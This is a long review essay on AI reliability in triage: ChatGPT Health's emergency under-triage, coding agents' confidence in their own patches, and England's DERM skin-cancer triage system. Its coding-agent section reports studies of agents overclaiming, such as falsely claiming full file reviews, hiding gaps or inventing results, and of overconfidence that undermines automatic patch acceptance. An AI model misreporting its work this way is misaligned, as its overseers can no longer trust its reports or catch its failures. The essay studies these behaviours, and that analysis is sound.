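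Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be rare in the training data. This is a guess, because they tested only the finished product. The model's good results on textbook emergencies count against it, since those cases are severe too. A better guess is that the model has seen many descriptions of a typical stroke and few of an emergency that still looks mild.

Adding the textbook cases lowers the rate from 51.6% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither set was chosen to match the mix of emergencies people actually ask about, so the 51.6% also shouldn't be taken as the share of real emergencies the product would miss.

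### Remarks from friends and family

Some of the experimental conditions tested the effect of surface cues, which can sway a language model much as a hospital's marker can sway an X-ray classifier. Half of the answers were replies to patient messages that included someone else's opinion. Usually a friend or relative played the symptoms down, but sometimes the remark was a false alarm.

In the cases with two acceptable levels, such a remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 8 of 240 (3.3%) to 32 of 240 (13.3%). The paper gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5. The paper's figure is higher because it comes from a model that compares answers to the same case, whereas the raw figure mixes cases where the recommendation rarely shifts with cases where it shifts easily.

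For example, a remark might multiply the odds of a shift by 10 in every case. In half the cases, the chance of a shift rises from 1% to about 9%, and in the other half it rises from 50% to about 91%. The average chance therefore rises from about 25% to about 50%, an odds ratio of only about 3.

The effect was less alarming than it sounds. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear cases, so they don't explain the missed emergencies.

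### Crisis notices

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a crisis line. One case described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though normal results don't make such a patient safer. The recommended urgency was the same in both versions.

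Across seven scenarios of this kind, each in two versions, the banner appeared in 4 of 14 cases. It appeared in one of the six cases where the patient had identified a method and in three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted, since identifying a method usually signals greater danger. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The laboratory results concern only one patient, but they are stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable, because nothing else in the message changed.

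### Race, sex and stigma

The patient's race, sex and difficulties with insurance, transport or work had no significant effect on the advice, but the test was too small to rule out an effect of race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are consistent with a true rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. In the diabetes case with laboratory results, four of eight answers for Black patients were under-triaged, compared with one of eight for white patients. This gap is worth testing with more cases.

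Other details can matter more than race. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues used emergency records from two American hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. All three did well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to a record and checked whether the choice changed.

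*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These were the largest effects, and the results varied a lot between models. Stigmatising wording did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral wording of the same fact. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

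This design has an advantage over written cases because the hospital records show which patient actually got worse. But it can't show whether a model should ignore such details altogether. Frequent visitors might be less ill on average than other patients, and a model would then sometimes be right to use that fact. The experiment also compared two patients at a time, while a triage nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room.

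*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports discriminatory behaviour by LLMs on another set of emergency records, using 32 patient characteristics that can stand in for social or economic background. An audit that varies only race and sex could miss such effects.

### OpenAI's reply and the format of the test

OpenAI objected to how the Mount Sinai team had questioned the chatbot. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and didn't allow it to ask anything.

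Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this matters. They gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. They used only one of the 16 conditions, in which the patient was a white man, nobody else made a remark, and he had no trouble getting care. When a model answered in its own words, two AI judges converted its main recommendation into a letter.

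| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed across formats, but emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. Much of this variation may come from the scoring. For diabetic ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges usually scored this as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale has no level for "today". But each format produced a new set of answers, so the advice may also have changed.

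The letter format doesn't always make models look better. On a different asthma case, generated by language models under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage failures, but the researchers now say this doesn't hold in general.

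They also question the standard used to judge the answers. A physician who reviewed some of the answers didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers. Of the 32 answers to other cases, 5 were under-triaged by ChatGPT Health.

Still, the format can't explain everything. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department in all 12 answers. With the same prompt and only small variations in the patient's details, ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. So the version OpenAI released in January was probably worse at this case than the models in the later test.

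### What real users type

Ramaswamy and colleagues think their written cases made the test easier than real use. They cite a randomised Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice even when the chatbot's guidance is correct. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what the patient left out. In their test, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question.

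Both effects can be large. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90% of complete cases, but in only 40% of cases where the user leaves out the most important symptom. If 30% of users leave it out, the advice is right for 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% of users. If one in five of those who get the right advice then misapplies it, 60% of all users act correctly on it. A follow-up question that recovers the symptom from half of those who omitted it would raise that share to 66%. The chatbot would score 90% on a test that used only complete cases, with or without the follow-up question.

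Researchers have to test whole conversations to find out which effect is larger. *CARE-Bench* similarly argues that a single message can't show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks about a symptom gets the same reply. This would test whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but testing whether people understand and follow its advice still requires studies with real users.

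### Tests of newer models

The product has changed since January. The Mount Sinai team tested a version based on GPT-5-mini, when OpenAI was offering it to a limited number of users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 23 July, announced the product's release to users across the United States. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. More than 70% of early testers had asked health questions outside the Health section, so testing that section alone would miss much of how people use ChatGPT for health.

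The evidence that these models are better comes mainly from OpenAI. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as OpenAI's most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations. Nick Tiller, who led a separate study of health chatbots, told WTOP News in July 2026 that the models he had tested were already outdated, but that he hadn't seen an audit of the current ones (*ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health*).

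Other tests of chatbots give mixed results. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right on 89% of cases and generally recognised emergencies, though they more often confused routine appointments with staying at home. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT understated how urgently care was needed in 10% of its answers, compared with 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 answers that needed one.

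### Confidence and calibration

A chatbot could pass doubtful cases to a nurse if its confidence were lower when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that asking chatbots to rate their confidence wouldn't identify the cases they get wrong. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. Sending a nurse only the answers with lower ratings would have given her about 73 to review, with none of the missed emergencies among them.

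Hospital triage models, which predict whether emergency patients will deteriorate, have a longer record. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage published between 2010 and 2025. Four studies of adults in emergency departments gave a pooled AUROC of 0.874, but nearly all the variation in their results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The AUROC in a new study in a similar setting would likely fall between about 0.80 and 0.92.

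The review found that studies of prediction models often reported calibration poorly and lacked adequate external validation. Without that evidence, a hospital can't use the pooled AUROC to decide where to set its threshold. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI triage could avoid 12–38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while adding 45–120 false alarms, but these are projections from assumed disease rates and thresholds.

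Language models may work better than older methods on unfamiliar patients. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to distribution shift and missing data in emergency triage. This is a reason to test them further in hospitals, where staff can take measurements that a chatbot's user can't take at home.

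## Coding agents asked whether their work succeeded

An AI system's reports about its own work are easier to compare with the results in coding than in medicine, because programmers can run tests on a program, while patients often can't check a chatbot's advice. Coding agents are language models that read a project's files, edit the code and run commands over many steps. They produce a patch, a set of changes to the code, which someone normally reviews before it becomes part of the program.

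*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) considers a way to reduce human review of coding agents' patches. The agent estimates the probability that its patch is correct, and the team automatically accepts patches with high estimates and sends the rest to a human reviewer. This is safe only if patches with high estimates usually work.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, where the best systems went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But that score measures how often an agent writes a working patch, not whether it can recognise the patches that don't work, which it would need to do for patches to be accepted automatically.

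### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to several files. Three models attempted each task, and the benchmark's tests determined whether each patch worked. Separate copies of each model estimated its chance of success. Before the work, they saw the task description and the existing code, and afterwards they saw the finished patch. They could read files but not run code, so they couldn't test the patch.

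The table includes a version in which the model had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
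| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Estimates made after the work averaged 34 to 55 percentage points above the actual success rates. The estimates also ranked the patches poorly. GPT's AUROC of 0.58 is only slightly better than guessing, and its confidence interval includes 0.5.

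In the ordinary review after the work, the models gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. Averaged over the three models, about 28 of every 100 patches worked and 72 failed, so accepting every patch rated 70% or higher would let through about 52 failed ones. Even if all 28 working patches were also accepted, 52 of the 80 accepted patches, or 65%, would be wrong.

Seeing the patch didn't improve the models' ranking of tasks and may have made it worse. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after, although none of the differences is statistically significant. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because of uncertainty about the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its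 estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The researchers also asked for estimates when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts, and its average estimate at the 75% mark was 17%, below its actual success rate. The drop did not help identify failures, because Claude's estimates fell more on average in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points).

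### Correcting the level without improving the ranking

An operator could lower the estimates to match the true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts each score into a probability. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling changes the scores but not their order.

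Rescaling the estimates did not make them better at identifying good patches. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates would be close to 35%. A team that accepts patches without review only when the estimate is above 90% would still have to review nearly every patch.

The team would also have to fit the curve again if it moved to a harder project where fewer patches work.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern on two sets of programming problems. Recalibrating the probabilities greatly reduced their average error, but they were barely better than giving every problem the benchmark's overall pass rate.

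### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Asking agents to look for bugs worked better than asking them whether the patch was correct. In one task, an agent had to make a book identifier available in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches, but the patch failed. An agent asked whether the patch was correct gave it an 85% chance. An agent asked to look for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results anyway, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

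Across all three models, this instruction reduced the share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. By the earlier calculation, about 32 failed patches and at most 28 working ones out of every 100 patches would pass the threshold, so more than half of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it only made the estimates more pessimistic. Rescaling is a better way to lower them and takes almost no computation. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini may have found some of the faults, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

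### Errors in the benchmark

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated check with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

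Some of the tests require details that the task description never mentions, such as a particular class name, so they reject patches that work. An agent confident in such a patch would have been right, but Kaddour and colleagues would have counted it as overconfident. The table shows how much this could matter if the tests wrongly rejected 15 or 30 of each model's 100 patches.

| Working patches wrongly rejected | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
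|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| 15 of 100 | 50% | 37% | 42% |
| 30 of 100 | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

If every broken task had rejected a patch that worked, Claude's overconfidence would nearly disappear and GPT's would shrink to 8 points. That is unlikely, because some broken tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so incomplete that they accept unfinished work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The 30% figure is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

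Wrong labels would have less effect on the ranking. Suppose a share $w$ of the recorded failures actually worked, and the model rated them like other working patches. Comparing them with recorded successes would give an AUROC of 0.5, so

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-w)\times\text{true AUROC} + w\times 0.5$$

GPT's measured AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true value of about 0.60 if 15 of its 65 recorded failures actually worked, or about 0.65 if 30 did. Either value would still be too low to identify the patches that are safe to accept.

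Even tests that check what the task asks for can be too lenient. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds the kind of requirements a reviewer would enforce. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34.3%) failed these extra checks. A confidence estimate that perfectly predicted the ordinary test results would still have marked those 221 patches as successful.

The sample is also small. Only 22 of Gemini's patches worked, so its AUROC depends on very few successes. The study shows that the average estimates were well above the measured success rates, but it can't show which model or kind of review ranks patches best.

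### Later models

The models in that study are no longer current. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may not be genuine, because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But a model that succeeds more often will be less overconfident even if its estimates of its own success stay the same.

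Current agents still fail often on harder work. *sudo L7* (2026) tests them on 60 tasks meant to resemble a senior engineer's job. No agent passed much more than half of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 built a new system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. The tests passed because the new code worked, but they couldn't show that it was unnecessary.

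Calibration on ordinary questions has improved in some models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for its successor, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.37 when it judged its own patches, so good calibration on questions is weak evidence of good calibration on patches. Other recent models are still overconfident on questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time.

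Many agents don't give a probability and just report that they have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared such reports from 12 models with logs of what the models had done. The agents had to review every file in a set, but in 67.9% of runs they left some unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

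An agent may also notice a problem and carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it couldn't properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it stopped and gave the correct reason, without inventing a result, in only 26 of those.

Sending doubtful patches to a person helps only if the person finds the defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained hidden defects, then rated their confidence in the final solution from 1 to 5. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a defect unresolved.

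### Why training may make agents overconfident

One likely cause is that training often rewards success but gives no credit for admitting failure. For example, if a passing patch earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an agent with a 30% chance of passing the tests earns 0.3 points on average by submitting a patch and 0 by reporting that it couldn't solve the task. The agent therefore learns to submit every time. It also loses no points by describing a failed patch as complete.

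Chen and colleagues show that changing the reward can change this behaviour. Without changing GPT-5.5 itself, they searched for better instructions and control software for it, scoring each version only on tasks that the agent should decline. On the terminal tasks used in the search, the share it handled correctly rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. They ran a similar search on customer-service tasks for a shop. On new tasks of that kind, the chosen version was no better at declining impossible requests, and its success on possible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A search that also rewarded completing possible tasks avoided that loss, but the version it chose handled only two more of the 32 new impossible requests correctly.

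A model may also learn to agree with what it has already written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but only 0.89–0.92 in the conversation where they had just written the patch. This can't be the main cause of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because their reviewing models saw each patch in a separate session. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% against 72%).

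Training can also make a model's word choices more certain without making them more reliable. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model on recorded attempts at text games and online shopping tasks. Before training, the certainty of the model's word choices predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, that certainty was much higher overall, and in two of the three environments it was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones.

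These explanations are plausible, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't compare models trained in different ways, so their study can't show how much each explanation contributes.

### Predicting success from the agent's steps

A developer can instead train a separate model on past attempts to predict whether an agent succeeded. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded the probability an agent assigned to each word it wrote. They summarised each attempt in 48 numbers, such as how certain the agent was at the first and last steps and how much its certainty changed in between. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from these numbers.

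They tested whether the predictor worked on other sets of questions without further training. The table compares this predictor with one trained directly on the new set.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
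| Simple factual questions | GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The predictor transferred well between similar questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked attempts as well as a predictor trained on that set, but its probabilities were far off, probably because agents get very few of these questions right and many of the exam questions it was trained on. It therefore overestimated the chance of success. A modest number of checked answers from the new set could correct the probabilities. On GPQA, the ranking was worse too.

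Zhang and colleagues also trained one predictor on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. It was better calibrated than a predictor trained on GAIA itself (calibration error of 0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). None of these tests involved repairing software.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three small open models on coding tasks. They recorded each model's internal activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the attempt, and trained a predictor of success on the averages. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for word probabilities alone. This is considerably better than the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but the tasks were much shorter, with at most ten turns. The predictor also learned from other tasks in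 the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar project. Teams that use commercial models usually can't see the activations.

Hathidara trained the agent itself to give better estimates of whether it would succeed. The agent attempted each household task in a text game six times and gave its confidence at every step. Training rewarded estimates close to the final result, which was scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward used. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

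The agent also became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty about the outcome depended mainly on the task rather than on individual steps. This would explain why models in Kaddour and colleagues' study could estimate success at least as well before seeing the patch as after. Such an estimate could help a team decide which tasks to give an agent, but it would be little help in choosing between two patches for the same task.

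Hathidara then trained the agent again on a second text game. This time the agent did get better at telling its own attempts apart, but only in the first few steps. The improvement disappeared when Hathidara counted all the steps of an attempt.

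## Cancer checks with fewer doctors: skin lesions in England and mammograms in Sweden

A test or a user will often reveal a mistake in a coding agent's patch, but when an AI system wrongly clears someone of cancer, the mistake can stay hidden for years because the patient goes home and nobody looks again. In England, a system called DERM can discharge people from the urgent skin-cancer pathway without a doctor's review. In a Swedish trial, an AI risk score decided whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram.

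### How DERM decides whom to discharge

British dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days, but NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that 120,000 people waited longer in 2023/24.

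DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to take some of the other 94% out of the queue. After a GP refers a patient, trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels. Three are the main skin cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), three are early or possible precursors of cancer, and the last is "benign". If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the most serious label.

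When DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with a letter explaining the result and when to seek further help. If DERM gives any other label, a dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides what to do. A hospital can also pay for a "second read", in which a dermatologist checks the benign cases before discharge. Without a second read, DERM decides which patients to discharge and routes the rest to a dermatologist.

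About a quarter of lesions on the pathway never reach DERM and go to a dermatologist instead, because they are under a nail, covered by hair, on the palm or sole, or otherwise unsuitable. Deciding in advance which cases the model shouldn't answer is a simple way to handle out-of-distribution cases, but it depends on the person taking the photos to spot them. One clinician warned in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that a healthcare assistant may not recognise an ulcerated lesion as unsuitable.

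Rare skin cancers are harder to exclude, because nobody knows a lesion is one until it is diagnosed. DERM has no label for them, so it can send such a patient to a dermatologist only if it misclassifies the cancer as a condition on its list.

### NICE's decision of May 2025

NICE's committee at first recommended only more research. Skin Analytics and NHS England objected that delay also harms patients, because dermatologists spend their time on harmless moles while cancers wait in the non-urgent queue. A review panel then decided that the committee hadn't followed NICE's rules for early decisions. The committee had already accepted that DERM was likely to help and that hospitals could manage the risks, which was enough for conditional use under those rules. The recommendation changed because the panel applied the rules differently, not because of new evidence.

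The final guidance, published on 1 May 2025, lets hospitals use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, it tells them to monitor DERM's accuracy and to have a professional review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) names two gaps that the company must fill before the committee can recommend routine use:

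- how accurate DERM is for people with black or brown skin
- how it affects the rest of the service, including appointments, biopsies, waiting times and costs.

A direct comparison with dermatologists who work from photographs would help, but the plan doesn't count it as essential.

The conditions bind hospitals only loosely. In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics tells hospitals that the measures to reduce risk are "guidance only" and that it alone must produce evidence. NHS England suggests that a hospital start with a second read and drop it "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but doesn't specify how many cases, or what rate of missed cancers, should justify that confidence.

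### How accurate DERM is

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same lesions. In DERM-005 the dermatologists worked from photographs, which is called teledermatology, and in DERM-003 they saw the patients in person. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Study and method | Sensitivity (cancers caught) | Specificity (other lesions cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
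| DERM-005, teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |
| DERM-003, DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
| DERM-003, face-to-face review | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |

NICE correctly concluded that there was no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither study was designed to show that the two are equally good. The DERM-005 results are consistent with DERM missing anywhere from 2% to 15% of cancers. The study included only seven melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, and DERM and the dermatologists each missed one.

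The company's routine NHS data are much larger, covering 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023. They show a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, but these figures are based on only the 27,747 lesions that were assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a usable final outcome.

### Patients with black or brown skin

Doctors often describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). No patients in DERM-003 had black skin, and 1% of those in DERM-005 did. Most other studies didn't report skin types. An overall sensitivity of 97% could therefore hide a much lower one for patients with black skin, because they contribute so little to the average.

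Skin Analytics replies that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in patients with skin types V and VI since 2020. The company says these patients make up 6–8% of its NHS cases, but doesn't say how many of them had cancer.

By May 2025 the company had found more than 15,500 cancers, according to Daly in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*. Less than 0.5% of British skin-cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. If the share were about the same among DERM's patients, they would account for at most roughly 80 of those cancers. Missing none of the 80 would be encouraging, but it could still happen if DERM's true miss rate were 3% or 4%. The evidence for melanoma alone would be far weaker, because only some of the 80 cancers would be melanomas.

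Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics, says that DERM has the right approval to discharge patients of every skin type by itself. But the company's *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) states that it has mainly evaluated DERM on skin types I to IV and that users should be careful with other types.

Keeping a professional's review for these patients adds little work. Skin Analytics estimates that its platform would send only 2–4% of all patients to a clinician under this rule. The company also fairly points out that doctors are less accurate on darker skin and more often put these patients on the slow waiting list, so a professional's review is an extra check but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

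### The dermatologists' objections

In December 2022 the British Association of Dermatologists published a letter criticising the use of AI in urgent skin-cancer referrals. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) reproduces the letter's arguments. The dermatologists wrote that studies had overestimated the systems' accuracy by not reflecting the full range of clinical practice, which includes more than 2,000 skin diseases. They feared that AI would miss rare but serious cancers and thought a consultant still needed to confirm each benign result.

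The company answered that DERM doesn't need to recognise 2,000 diseases, only to separate possible cancers from harmless lesions. It didn't claim DERM was perfect, but pointed to recent results in which DERM had caught all 161 cancers it assessed in Birmingham and all 62 in West Suffolk. The company said it had introduced the second read to reassure hospitals and planned to remove it.

The reply answers part of the objection, since a triage system can be useful without naming every rash. But only two of those 223 cancers were rare, too few to show how DERM handles cancers that aren't on its list. Later results have also fallen short of the perfect scores.

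By July 2025 the British Association of Dermatologists had changed its tone. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025), the head of its AI group said dermatologists were keen to see whether AI could safely reduce the number of urgent referrals. The association now asks for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training, and it warns that AI won't improve services automatically.

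### Why missed cancers stay out of sight

To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need to know about the cancers it missed. Patients whom the test flags usually have a biopsy or see a specialist, which reveals their true diagnosis. Patients whom it clears usually have neither. If researchers calculate accuracy only from patients with a known diagnosis, they introduce verification bias: they leave out most of the missed cancers, which makes the test look better than it is.

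For example, 10,000 lesions might include 600 cancers. The system flags 540 of them and discharges the other 60, so its true sensitivity is 90%. Biopsies confirm all 540. Of the 60 patients sent home with cancer, 15 return to the same hospital during the follow-up period. The hospital therefore knows of 555 cancers, of which the system caught 540, and reports a sensitivity of 97.3%.

A second read reduces the bias. Suppose a dermatologist checks the benign cases and finds 30 of the 60 missed cancers. The hospital now knows of 570 cancers and reports a sensitivity of 94.7%, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

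In the same example, reported sensitivity rises from 94.7% to 97.3% when the hospital drops the second read, although the system hasn't changed and more patients with cancer are sent home. Skin Analytics explained in its 2022 reply that it had calculated DERM's sensitivity from the cases in which a second reader overturned a discharge. A hospital that moves to autonomous use therefore loses both the person who corrected DERM's mistakes and the main way of finding them.

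Hospitals can partly replace this check by following up discharged patients. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the government commissioned, looked for patients who came back within six months and found no sign of wrong discharges after a second read. But this follow-up could miss slow-growing cancers and patients who go to a different hospital.

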